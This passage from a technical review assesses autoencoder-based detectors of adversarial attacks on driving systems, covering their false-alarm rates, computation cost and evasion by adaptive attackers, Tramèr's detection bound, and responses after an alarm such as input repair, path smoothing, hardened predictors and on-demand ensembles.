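| Argoverse 2, random | 0.55 (0.28) | 0.77 (0.47) | 0.94 (0.87) |
| Argoverse 2, sideways | 0.54 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.48) | 0.98 (0.99) |

Reconstruction is clearly better than the other methods that need no attack examples, but those methods perform poorly. Jiao and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, although their F1 scores allow a rough estimate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and they calculate it at the threshold that catches 80% of attacks. At that threshold, the reconstruction detector's F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.65 mean that only 40–55% of its alarms were right. If about a quarter of the test paths were attacked, as the precision of the near-random baselines suggests, the detector flagged roughly 20–40% of normal vehicles.

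If errors are independent, a detector with even a 20% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag at least one of ten nearby vehicles 89% of the time. The simple acceleration rule that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2022 caught 88% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 27%. The attacks and data differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it gives little reason to expect the autoencoder to do better in practice.

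The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 1–7% for the contrastive detector in three of the four tests. In the fourth, sideways attacks on Argoverse 2, the reported F1 of 0.99 can't be right, because F1 can't exceed 0.89 when recall is 0.8.

Jiao and colleagues did not test a plain VAE's reconstruction error, so we can't tell how much the intention and headway improve reconstruction. In the closest comparison, they used labelled attacks to train an SVM on the codes, with and without the driving information. For the second column below, the SVM was trained only on sideways attacks and tested on random ones.

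| Detector, random attacks on Argoverse 1 | Trained on random attacks | Trained on sideways attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain code with SVM | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Code with intention and headway, with SVM | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Contrastive code with SVM | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Reconstruction error, no attack examples | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The driving information makes a large difference in detecting attacks that are new to the detector, which is the most encouraging result in the study. It makes no difference for known attacks.

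The result is less encouraging for reconstruction error itself. The contrastive detector did better even on an attack it had not trained on, and the usual argument for reconstruction is that it copes with unknown attacks. The two attacks are fairly similar, though, since both use PGD against a prediction model and differ only in the goal. Reconstruction might do better on an attack made in another way, but the study didn't include one.

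The reconstruction detector works on two-second windows, but Jiao and colleagues do not measure how much of an attack must occur before it reacts. This could matter as much as the ROC area for a car about to brake for a predicted cut-in.

### The cost of a second network

A monitor also has to run on the vehicle's computer alongside everything else. In the emergency-braking system, the networks that control the car take about 3.9 ms per frame on a desktop graphics card. The detector takes nearly five times as long, even with five copies of each frame. A graphics card can usually decode several copies at once, so better programming could probably shorten the detector's time. Currently, the detector can't keep up with the camera at 20 copies, so the delays of 3 and 9 frames at those two settings are possible only in a simulator that pauses until the detector finishes.

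One alternative is a single network that both drives and detects. In 2021, Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey, in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, argued that a separate VAE uses too much time and computing power, and that its performance depends on choices such as the code length, for which there is no standard value. They replaced the final layers of a steering network with a layer that stores a typical feature vector $W_k$ for each possible output $k$. For an image with features $f(x)$, the network calculates

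$$\phi_k(x) = \lVert f(x) - W_k \rVert^2, \qquad P(\text{reject} \mid x) = \prod_k \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda - \phi_k(x)}} .$$

An image far from every stored vector gets a high rejection probability. With ten outputs and $\lambda = 5$, the probability is 0.94 if all ten squared distances are 10, and 0.02 if one of them is 1 instead. The network raises an alarm at a probability of 0.6.

Burruss and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car controlled by a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. Their attack was a black line across the track. The ordinary steering network crashed the car, while the modified network detected the line and stopped the car. On 908 clean and 120 attacked images, the modified network had an F1 score of 93.5%. They report a detection time of 44 ms, slightly longer than one camera frame.

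The method only works for a fixed set of outputs, so the steering had to move in steps of 6 degrees. That may be good enough for a toy car but would be too coarse on a motorway. The test also compared the network only with an ordinary steering network, so it shows that using a single network is practical, but not that this network detects attacks as well as a VAE.

| Monitor | Reported time | Hardware |
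|---|---|---|
| VAE with five copies per frame, Cai and colleagues | 19 ms | Desktop graphics card |
| VAE on transmitted features, Yousefi and Debroy | 6.5–46.9 ms | Server graphics card |
| Camera and time consistency, Sahu and colleagues | 0.16 ms | Workstation graphics card |
| Steering network with rejection, Burruss and colleagues | 44 ms | Raspberry Pi 3 |

The hardware differs too much to rank the methods by speed, and the 0.16 ms may be an average over many inputs processed together. Still, AD² plausibly needs much less computation than a VAE, because it has only 1.1 million parameters and no decoder. For the VAE on transmitted features, the time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, from about 6.5 ms for 43,000 numbers to 47 ms for 401,000.

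Reconstruction can also add very little computation to an existing driving network if it reuses features the network has already calculated. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that CoP only rescales these features before projecting them, and that neither CoP nor CoRP needs more computation as the number of training images grows. In the test by Sahu and colleagues, however, such a score reliably separated only the blur.

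## Why some attacks are missed

A reconstruction detector can miss an attack because the change to the input is very small, because the altered input looks normal, or because the attacker designed the attack to evade the detector. A more accurate autoencoder may help against small changes, but it does little against the other two.

### Changes smaller than the copying error

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Researchers often let an attacker change each one by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from 0 to 1. As *Auto-ART* (2026) notes, this is the limit for one of the main rankings on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant models. The squared size of the whole change is then at most

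$$3072 \times (8/255)^2 \approx 3.0 .$$

If a VAE's reconstructions are typically off by 0.1 per value, the squared error on a clean image is $3072 \times 0.1^2 \approx 30.7$. The adversarial change raises this total by about a tenth if it is unrelated to the reconstruction's existing errors and doesn't alter the reconstruction.

Some clean images are much harder to reconstruct than others, and this variation can easily hide an attack that raises the reconstruction error by only a tenth. Suppose the errors on clean images are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30% of their average, or 9.2. A threshold that flags 1% of clean images would then catch only about 2.3% of attacked ones, and the ROC area would be 0.59. To be caught half the time at the same threshold, an attack would have to change each pixel value by about 21/255. Larger images don't help, because the error added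 by the attack, the error on clean images and the variation between scenes all grow with the number of pixels.

This calculation ignores any effect the attack has on the autoencoder's copy of the input. That effect is probably why Cai and colleagues' braking detector caught such a small attack. Without it, detection depends heavily on the attack's size, which fits the results of Sahu and colleagues, whose two reconstruction methods detected blur but not ghost objects.

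### Attacks that look normal

Sharper reconstructions don't help detect an attack if the altered input looks like normal data. Suppose a car drifts half a metre towards the next lane over two seconds and then continues straight. Many drivers do this without meaning to change lanes, so an autoencoder trained on ordinary traffic can reconstruct the path with almost no error. A prediction model may still classify the drift as the start of a cut-in and make the vehicle behind brake.

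In the plane example, this attack lies entirely in the plane. Its reconstruction error is close to zero, so no threshold can catch it without flagging nearly every input. The detector would need other evidence, such as the car's later positions, but those arrive after the planner has had to react.

An attack path that stays within the limits of real driving can still look unusual. Zhang and colleagues' simple acceleration check caught most of their realistic attack paths.

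Autoencoders can also accurately reconstruct inputs that are clearly not normal data. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained each autoencoder on a single handwritten digit and tested it on all ten. The autoencoder trained only on zeros reconstructed some other digits better than it did 48% or more of new zeros. Any error threshold low enough to catch those digits would also flag about half of the zeros.

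Their explanation is that a decoder can produce an output for any code, including codes far from those of the training data. In the plane example, the point $(50, 50, 0)$ has no reconstruction error at all, even if every clean point lies within a few units of the centre. They therefore proposed also measuring how far the input's code $z$ lies from the average training code $\mu$, using the Mahalanobis distance

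$$D_M(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training codes. This counts distance in standard deviations. A shift of 1 adds little in a direction where codes normally vary by 2, but a lot where they vary by 0.1. The combined score is

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{D_M(x)}{\sigma_D} + \frac{\ell(x)}{\sigma_\ell} ,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the reconstruction loss. Dividing each part by its standard deviation on held-out normal images keeps either one from dominating.

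The table gives the false-alarm rate on the familiar digit when the threshold catches 95% of the others.

| Familiar digit | Reconstruction error alone | With latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 41% |
| 5 | 27% | 66% |
| 7 | 39% | 21% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 63% |
| Average of all ten | 42% | 31% |

Adding the distance reduced false alarms for eight digits and increased them for two, 1 and 5. The increase for 1 was tiny. The autoencoder for 5 had a code of only two numbers, which may be too short for distances between codes to be informative.

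The combined score also made the code length matter less. Lengthening the code from 8 to 64 numbers raised the false-alarm rate for zeros from 4% to 28% with reconstruction error alone, but the rate stayed below 4% with the combined score.

Latent distance takes little computation and seems worth adding, but the evidence is limited because Denouden and colleagues used simple digits and ordinary autoencoders, and tested no attacks. The method is also meant to detect inputs with unusual codes. The drifting car's code would lie among those of ordinary drivers, so neither part of the score would be high.

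### Attackers who know the detector

The figure of 3.0 in the image example is based on an attacker who ignores the autoencoder. Suppose the copy stays fixed and is wrong by exactly 0.1 at every value. A change of 8/255 per value could then lower the squared error from 30.7 to 14.5 or raise it to 53, depending on its direction. In practice the copy would also change, so these limits are rough, but they show that an attacker who knows the detector can move the score much further than one who doesn't.

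MagNet, which combined detectors with an autoencoder that repaired inputs, failed under such testing. The title of a paper cited in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* (2018) describes MagNet as "not robust to adversarial examples".

Detectors can fail almost completely against attacks designed to evade them. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained six networks to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, using CIFAR-10, images of house numbers, and photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet. On ordinary attacks, every network had an ROC area of 1.00 on all three datasets. On attacks designed against both the classifier and the detector, the average area fell to about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and to almost zero on the other two.

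An area near zero is far worse than guessing, since it means the detector nearly always scores attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The figures show that a perfect score against ordinary attacks is no evidence that a detector will resist adaptive ones. These detectors were trained on attacked examples and were not autoencoders, so how far a VAE's performance would fall remains unknown from these results.

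An attacker may also want to cause an alarm. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found that imperceptible changes could increase an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They studied detectors that classify an image as AI-generated when the error is low, so the increase let fake images pass as real. In a vehicle that treats a high error as a sign of attack, the same effect would raise an alarm.

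That study did not test whether this works against a driving system's autoencoder, but it seems quite possible. The attacker could then force the system into robust mode without fooling the perception model. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary clean driving would not reveal this weakness.

### Detecting attacks and resisting them

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that recognising an attacked input is closely linked to classifying it correctly. Researchers have often assumed that recognising it is easier.

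The proof compares two kinds of error rate. Let $x$ be a clean input with correct label $y$, and let $x'$ be any altered version within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. For a classifier $f$ that must always answer, the robust risk is the probability that at least one altered version gets a wrong label:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = P\big(\text{some } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\big).$$

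The unaltered input counts as one of these versions. A classifier $g$ with a detector can also reject an input, written $\bot$. Its robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(g) = P\big(g(x) \neq y, \text{ or some } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } g(x') \notin \{y, \bot\}\big).$$

Rejecting an attacked input is acceptable, but rejecting a clean one counts as an error. Otherwise, a detector that rejected everything would be perfect.

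Now suppose that $g$ succeeds on a certain clean input for all changes up to $\epsilon$. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects and gives the right answer for all changes up to $\epsilon/2$:

1. The attacker moves the clean input $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $x'$.
2. The new classifier runs $g$ on $x'$. If $g$ accepts it, the label must be right, because $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
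3. If $g$ rejects $x'$, the new classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that $g$ accepts. The search must succeed, because $x$ is one of these inputs and $g$ accepts it.
4. Whatever input it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so $g$ must label it correctly.

The new classifier therefore has a robust risk at $\epsilon/2$ no higher than the detector's risk at $\epsilon$. The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

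The search in step 3 is generally intractable for a neural network with thousands of inputs, so nobody could use this classifier in a car.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. Existing defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% for changes up to 8/255. On this evidence, a rejection option lets a defence handle changes about twice as large, which is useful but far from a complete solution.

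### What the reduction rules out

The result doesn't prove that any particular detector fails. It shows that a strong claim about detection is also a strong claim about classification. Tramèr used it to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave separate error rates, he bounded the combined risk by

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{error rate on clean inputs} .$$

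Twelve of the 14 papers made claims that implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, a 2019 claim by Miller and colleagues amounts to at least 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes with an L2 norm of up to 2.9. The best classifier then known reached only 30% for changes half that size. The most likely explanation is that the attacks were too weak, since most of the papers tested only fixed attacks.

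Raghuram and colleagues reported good results on handwritten digits for changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could turn one clean digit into another, and no detector could flag the result.

A detector could still be a real advance if unlimited computing time makes robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts that it does, because robust classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. They can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10 and still fail on new ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that more computing power and better synthetic training data both help. But the classifier in the proof uses its extra computing time after training, so this finding only slightly weakens the argument.

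The reduction also does not cover patches, which are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they change. This measure is not a proper distance, so the addition in step 4 can fail. This gap is serious for driving, where stickers and printed patches are among the more practical attacks.

The proof applies to limits on how far each point of a path may move. If a detector were reliable for shifts of up to 1 m, there would also be a slow predictor that is reliable for shifts of up to 0.5 m. The proof doesn't require class labels, so it also works for a distance estimate if "right" means, say, within 2 m of the truth.

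Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, made a comparison closer to a system with two modes. One defence can only raise an alarm about the model's answer, while the other can either raise an alarm or replace the answer with a better one. For classification, they proved that if either defence is possible, so is the other, and that converting between them doesn't require Tramèr's slow search. A detector can raise an alarm whenever the second defence raises one or gives a different answer from the model. MagNet similarly compared outputs for an input and its copy.

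That method fails when a question has many right answers, because two good models may then disagree about a clean input. Trajectory prediction could have this problem, since a car approaching a junction may plausibly turn or go straight on. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task in which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to correct answers but not to detect attacks. The task is highly artificial, so their result does not show that attacks on trajectory prediction are undetectable.

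### Hardened detectors

One response to these failures is to train the detector on adaptive attacks. Lapid and colleagues' method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and repeatedly retrains the detector on new attacks designed against both networks. The next table shows averages over the six detectors for one such attack, with changes of up to 16/255.

| Dataset | ROC area before | ROC area after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
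|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| House numbers | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

Smaller changes to the input were harder to detect. Attack success was measured at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, which makes the results much easier to interpret than ROC areas alone. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacks succeeded up to 17% of the time at some sizes of change. The improvement is very large, but the tests covered only the type of attack used in training and close relatives of it.

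When RADAR's detector rejects clean images by mistake, fewer of them get an accepted, correct answer. Lapid and colleagues overlook these false alarms when they say that RADAR involves no trade-off with accuracy on clean images because the classifier does not change. If the detector rejected 5% of clean images at random, a classifier that is right 93% of the time would give an accepted, correct answer for only about 88% of them. A 5% false-alarm rate per frame would also be far too high for a car.

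On CIFAR-10, the classifiers were wrong on about 6.7% of clean images. Adding the 5% false-alarm rate and the 1% attack success rate gives a combined risk of at most 12.7% at 16/255. If that held for every possible attack, the reduction would imply a classifier with at least 87% robust accuracy at 8/255, which is another reason for caution.

The classifier in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reached 73.71% at that size, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first on RobustBench. People also failed to recognise many of the inputs it misclassified, so a result 13 points higher would be remarkable. RADAR may have achieved that, but it seems more likely that a stronger attack would reduce its performance. The results are still a good reason to include adaptive attacks in a detector's training.

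### Attackers on a real road

Sahu and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks developed in the laboratory may be infeasible against real-time systems because of the computation they need and the access they assume. To evade a detector with sound waves or electromagnetic interference, an attacker would have to produce very precise patterns despite background noise. The camera also keeps moving, so the attacker has little time to correct mistakes.

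This is plausible for those two attacks, although Sahu and colleagues did not test it. An attack that must work from several distances and angles may also need larger changes, which are easier to detect. But the argument is much weaker for an attacker with access to the vehicle's software, who can change the digital image exactly. It is also weaker for a printed patch, which an attacker can spend weeks preparing, and for an attack that uses another car's path, which needs no precise control of pixels. Physical limits make some adaptive attacks harder, but designers should not assume they prevent all of them.

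### What a credible test should report

A credible test of a reconstruction detector should report at least:

- **The attacker's knowledge.** The test should include adaptive attacks on the whole system, covering the protected model, the detector and any repair step. It should also include attempts to provoke alarms.
- **The permitted changes.** For digital attacks, this means results at several sizes, including small ones. For physical attacks, it means stating which objects or signals the attacker can alter and from where.
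- **Errors at one threshold.** The false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the protected model's error on clean inputs should all come from the same setting. An ROC area alone cannot give a useful bound on robust risk.
- **The implied classifier.** Tramèr recommends reporting robust risk with detection directly, so that others can compare it with the best classifier at half the attack size.
- **Behaviour over time.** For a vehicle, the test should give false alarms per hour in varied clean conditions, as well as the detection delay.

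Martinović and colleagues' traffic-sign detector missed 6.1% of images attacked at a strength of 0.1 and had a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The classifier was wrong on 1.2% of clean signs. If these rates held against every attack of that strength, the risk bound would imply that a classifier exists that labels about 88% of signs correctly under any change of up to 0.05 per pixel value. The test can't support that conclusion because the attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

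## What changes in perception and prediction when the alarm is raised

An alarm is useful only if the system then responds better than it would have without one. One option is to hand control to a different network. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) described a test vehicle that ran several steering networks in parallel, each trained on one kind of road, and followed whichever one best reconstructed the camera image.

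### One network for each kind of road

Each network took an image of 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 outputs for the steering direction. Pomerleau added 960 outputs, one per pixel, and trained each network to steer like a human driver and reproduce its input at the same time. Training took about three minutes, during which a person drove a quarter to half a mile and the camera recorded several hundred images.

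The score is the correlation between the image $I$ and the reconstruction $R$,

$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar I\,\bar R}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R},$$

where the bars are averages over pixels and $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_R$ are standard deviations. A copy with half the contrast of the original still scores 1, although its squared error may be large. Pomerleau preferred this because the brightness and contrast of the copies could vary even on familiar roads.

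The reconstruction error $1-\rho$ of one network had a correlation of 0.92 with its steering error on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and ended as a two-lane street. This correlation comes from one drive, and the change from one lane to two probably accounts for much of it by raising both errors together. The vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph (48 km/h) by always using the network with the highest $\rho$.

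This design has an advantage over a separate VAE because the same hidden units produce the steering and the reconstruction, so a poor reconstruction is evidence about the features that the steering depends on. The drawback is that these units also have to encode details that don't matter for steering, although Pomerleau saw no harm from this in his tests. Each network's score is meaningful on its own, so the scores can show that none of the networks suits the scene.

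Pomerleau didn't test attacks, and choosing a network by road type wouldn't obviously help against them. An attacked image of a single-lane road still looks like a single-lane road, so the system would probably keep using the network the attacker targeted. A robust mode has to respond to the attack differently from that network.

### Repairing the input

A less disruptive response is to keep the model and replace its input. MagNet passed every accepted image through a repair network, whereas *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) repairs an input only after an alarm. The method protects the control policies of five simulated robots. Each policy is a network that turns a list of numbers describing the robot's state into movements. The list ranges from 11 numbers for a hopper to 376 for a humanoid.

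At each time step, the system works as follows.

1. A recurrent VAE, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, reconstructs the latest observation $o_t$ as $o'_t$.
2. The detector raises an alarm if the largest error in any coordinate exceeds a threshold $c$.
3. Without an alarm, the policy $\pi$ receives the original observation.
4. After an alarm, a second recurrent VAE, the denoiser, estimates what the clean observation would have been, and the policy acts on that estimate.

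In symbols, the action is

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(o_t) & \text{if } \lVert o_t - o'_t \rVert_\infty \le c, \\ \pi(\mathrm{den}(o_t)) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The detector's VAE is trained on normal data, but training the denoiser requires attacked observations paired with clean ones. Because attacking a moving robot could make it fall and break, Xiong and colleagues recorded 10 to 20 million normal observations per robot and calculated attacks on the recordings.

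The denoiser was trained on two attacks. One pushes the policy's action as far as possible from its usual choice, and the other steers the policy toward the action with the lowest predicted future reward. The denoiser was then tested on both of these and on two more, a learned attacker and one that plans a harmful sequence of actions.

They compared the result with ATLA, a form of adversarial training in which the policy learns while an attacker disturbs its observations. The table gives rewards for policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The last three columns are averages over the four attacks.

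| Robot | Clean, ATLA | Clean, repair | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, ATLA | Attacked, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,220 | 3,201 | 359 | 2,192 | 3,001 |
| Walker2d | 3,819 | 3,980 | 1,324 | 1,988 | 2,414 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,294 | 7,634 | 961 | 5,104 | 4,644 |
| Ant | 5,313 | 5,538 | 62 | 4,310 | 4,129 |
| Humanoid | 4,108 | 4,429 | 437 | 3,311 | 2,999 |

Repair is far better than no defence, and it outperforms ATLA on clean inputs for four of the five robots. Under attack, ATLA has the higher average reward for three robots and the better worst result for four. The gap is largest for Ant, where the most damaging attack left a reward of 3,765 with ATLA and 1,042 with repair.

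Xiong and colleagues report that repair performs better on average in six of ten comparisons. In four of those six, the repaired policies were trained with a different algorithm, TD3, and received higher rewards than the PPO policies even before any attack. The PPO results are therefore a fairer comparison, and they show a trade-off between clean performance and resistance to attack.

False alarms do little harm in this design. The detectors correctly classified at least 95% of clean observations, so the worst of them may have wrongly flagged one in 20. The defended policies still kept 91–100% of their original clean reward, presumably because the denoiser also learned to return clean observations nearly unchanged. A threshold that produces this many false alarms can be acceptable when an alarm only triggers denoising, but it would be unusable if an alarm triggered emergency braking.

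Xiong and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward lost under attack. If $V(o)$ is the expected future reward after observation $o$, and $\hat o$ is the attacked version, then

$$\max_o \big\{V(o) - V(\hat o)\big\} \le \beta \max_{o,\hat o} \lVert \mathrm{den}(\hat o) - o \rVert_2$$

for some constant $\beta$, provided that small changes in the policy's input cause only limited changes in its output. A good enough repair therefore guarantees good performance. But the proof sends every attacked observation through the denoiser, so it doesn't cover missed attacks. It also depends on the largest repair error, while the tests measured the average.

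The evidence that the defence works against adaptive attackers is weak. Rewards under the adaptive attacks ranged from 28% lower to 63% higher than under the original ones. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the original attack, so a higher reward means that the search for a stronger attack failed. Xiong and colleagues attribute this partly to the randomness of the VAEs.

A simpler explanation may be that the experiments didn't test an attacker who was trying to avoid detection. The main text describes an attack that lowers the detector's reconstruction error, but the formulas in the appendix maximise the distance between the detector's reconstruction and the clean observation. The attacked observation must stay close to the clean one, so if the experiments used those formulas, the larger distance would have made an alarm more likely.

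### Smoothing a flagged path

For trajectory prediction, the repair can be as simple as smoothing the observed path, which Zhang and colleagues did when their acceleration rule flagged it. They also tried an SVM trained on the size and direction of the acceleration, but the rule detected attacks better.

Averaging each position with its two neighbours weakens some attacks but also distorts normal driving. If an attack shifts positions alternately 0.3 m left and 0.3 m right, the average cuts the shift to 0.1 m. But if the car is really braking at 3 m/s² and the system records two positions a second, the same average moves every position by 0.25 m. A predictor trained on unsmoothed paths then receives slightly wrong positions for an ordinary manoeuvre. This is why, in tests, smoothing only the flagged paths did much less harm in normal cases than smoothing all of them.

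*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* repeated the comparison with another predictor, AgentFormer, and another dataset. The attacker could move each past position by up to 0.5 m. The errors below are average distances between the predicted and true positions for the best of five forecasts.

| Defence | Error on clean paths | Error on attacked paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 m | 5.09 m |
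| Smooth every path | 2.40 m | 4.43 m |
| Smooth flagged paths only | 2.08 m | 4.45 m |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 m | 3.81 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 m | 2.73 m |

Smoothing only the flagged paths keeps almost all of the benefit and cuts the harm on clean paths from 29% to 12%. But with or without a detector, smoothing removes only about 13% of the error under attack. It would also barely change a path that misleads the predictor without any jitter, as in the earlier example of a car that drifts towards the next lane.

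### Switching to a hardened model

RobustTraj, the method in the last row, hardens the predictor instead of changing the path. It reduces the error under attack by 46% and raises the error on clean paths by 3%. The hardened predictor ran all the time, with no switching, but the results still help estimate what a switch could save.

Adversarial training is harder for AgentFormer than for an image classifier because AgentFormer draws random latent codes to produce several possible futures. The randomness makes it hard to tell which way an attacker should move the path, so attacks made during training are weak. RobustTraj calculates the attack with the average code instead of a random one. An attacker can do the same, so random sampling in a VAE is not a dependable defence.

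The training loss then combines three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(X+\delta, Y) + \mathcal{L}(X, Y) + \beta\,\lVert f(X+\delta) - f(X)\rVert .$$

Here $X$ is the observed path, $\delta$ the attack, $Y$ the true future and $f$ the part of the network that encodes the path. The first term trains the network to forecast correctly under attack, the second keeps clean forecasts accurate, and the third keeps the encodings of clean and attacked paths close together. The method also generates more training paths from a model of how cars can move.

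On a smaller version of AgentFormer, training on strong attacks alone cut the error under attack by 43% but raised the error on clean inputs by 27%. The complete method avoided most of that increase, raising the error on clean inputs by only 4% while cutting the error under attack by 46%.

The small gain on clean inputs weakens the case for switching. With the full-size predictor, returning to the normal model on those inputs would reduce error by at most 0.05 m per forecast, compared with 0.66 m under plain adversarial training. A missed attack would bring back 2.36 m of error that RobustTraj removes.

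If the detector were as good as the acceleration rule, which caught 88% of attacked paths and flagged 27% of clean ones, switching would lower the average error on clean paths by less than 4 cm and raise it on attacked paths by 28 cm, compared with always using RobustTraj. Switching would therefore give a lower average error overall only if fewer than about 11% of paths were attacked. Even then, few engineers would add a detector and a second model to reduce the error by less than 4 cm.

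The averages also understate how much the difference under attack matters. When *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* connected the predictors to a planner, the model trained only on clean data led to ten collisions under attack, and the hardened model led to none. Those attacks resembled the ones used in training, though, so the result doesn't show how the hardened model would perform under a very different attack or on an unfamiliar road.

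### Extra computation on demand

Switching makes more sense when the robust mode is too slow to run all the time. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects a camera-based object detector against attacks such as printed patches that hide a stop sign. It generates up to ten variants of the base detector from random noise and combines their results.

For a layer with weights $\Theta$, each variant uses

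$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA ,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, so their product takes few numbers to describe. Each variant also shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image in its own way. A patch that fools the base detector often fails against some of the variants, and an attacker can't know the random noise in advance.

In the always-on mode, running the ten variants takes about 13 times as long as running the base detector. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, speed drops from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. Accuracy on clean images also drops slightly, from a mean average precision of 0.562 to 0.541.

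The on-demand mode normally runs only the base detector and a tracker that predicts where each object should appear next. Objects that recede or leave the view usually shrink or disappear gradually. If an object vanishes abruptly, the tracker continues to estimate its position, and after three missed frames the system runs the variants one at a time until it finds the object. This trigger doesn't use a VAE, although a reconstruction alarm could in principle start the same process.

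The table compares the modes. The last three rows give the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Measure | Base detector | Always on | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per frame, no attack | 1 | 13.1 | 1.03 |
| Average time per frame, under attack | 1 | 13.1 | 5.1 |
| Printed patch on a private road | up to 100%, depending on distance | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Outside test at 20 km/h, high-resolution patch | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
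| Outside test at 20 km/h, low-resolution patch | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |

The on-demand mode gives up some protection but saves a great deal of computation, which seems a good trade-off. However, its average time under attack doesn't show the worst case. If no variant finds the object, the system runs all ten and takes slightly longer than the always-on mode, nearly 200 ms per frame on the Jetson. That is about twice the 100 ms deadline that Wu and colleagues cite, so the system is most likely to miss the deadline when the attack is strongest.

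At 40 km/h, the car travels 1.7 m while the system waits for three missed frames at 20 frames a second, and almost 7 m at five frames a second. In simulated approaches to an attacked stop sign, neither the on-demand mode nor the always-on mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the always-on mode still missed none, but the on-demand mode occasionally missed one, and it did worse when the camera system ran at only 5 to 10 frames a second.

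Shortening the wait to one frame reduced the patch's success rate on the private road from 5.8% of frames to 3.3%, but nearly every momentary loss of an object then started the variants. With a wait of five frames, the patch succeeded in 7.9% of frames.

The trigger works only if the base detector has found the object at least once, so a patch that hid the sign from the start would never activate the variants. The system also doesn't address attacks that create fake objects. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew how the system generates its variants, and their success rate rose only from 19.5% to 25.7% at worst. Those tests used still images and the always-on mode, so they don't show whether an attacker could evade the on-demand trigger.

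### Holding the last trusted result

A system can also ignore the suspicious input and reuse its last trusted answer. *DieHard* (Terziyan, Bukovsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for classifiers that choose an action from a stream of observations. A detector, such as a VAE, checks each observation, and if the reconstruction error is above the threshold, the system repeats the action it chose for the last observation that passed.

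The demonstration uses synthetic data with four possible classes. In one printed run, which used an ordinary autoencoder, the detector caught all 114 anomalies among 800 test sequences and raised only four false alarms. But the fallback of holding the previous answer reduced accuracy on the anomalous sequences from 100%, with the classifier alone, to 21.1%.

There are two reasons for this. The classifier labeled the anomalies correctly, so there were no errors to fix. The program also picked the class of each sequence at random, so the previous answer was right only about a quarter of the time. Terziyan and colleagues conclude that holding the previous answer keeps the classifier stable. That is true in a narrow sense, but this run doesn't show that the held answers are correct.

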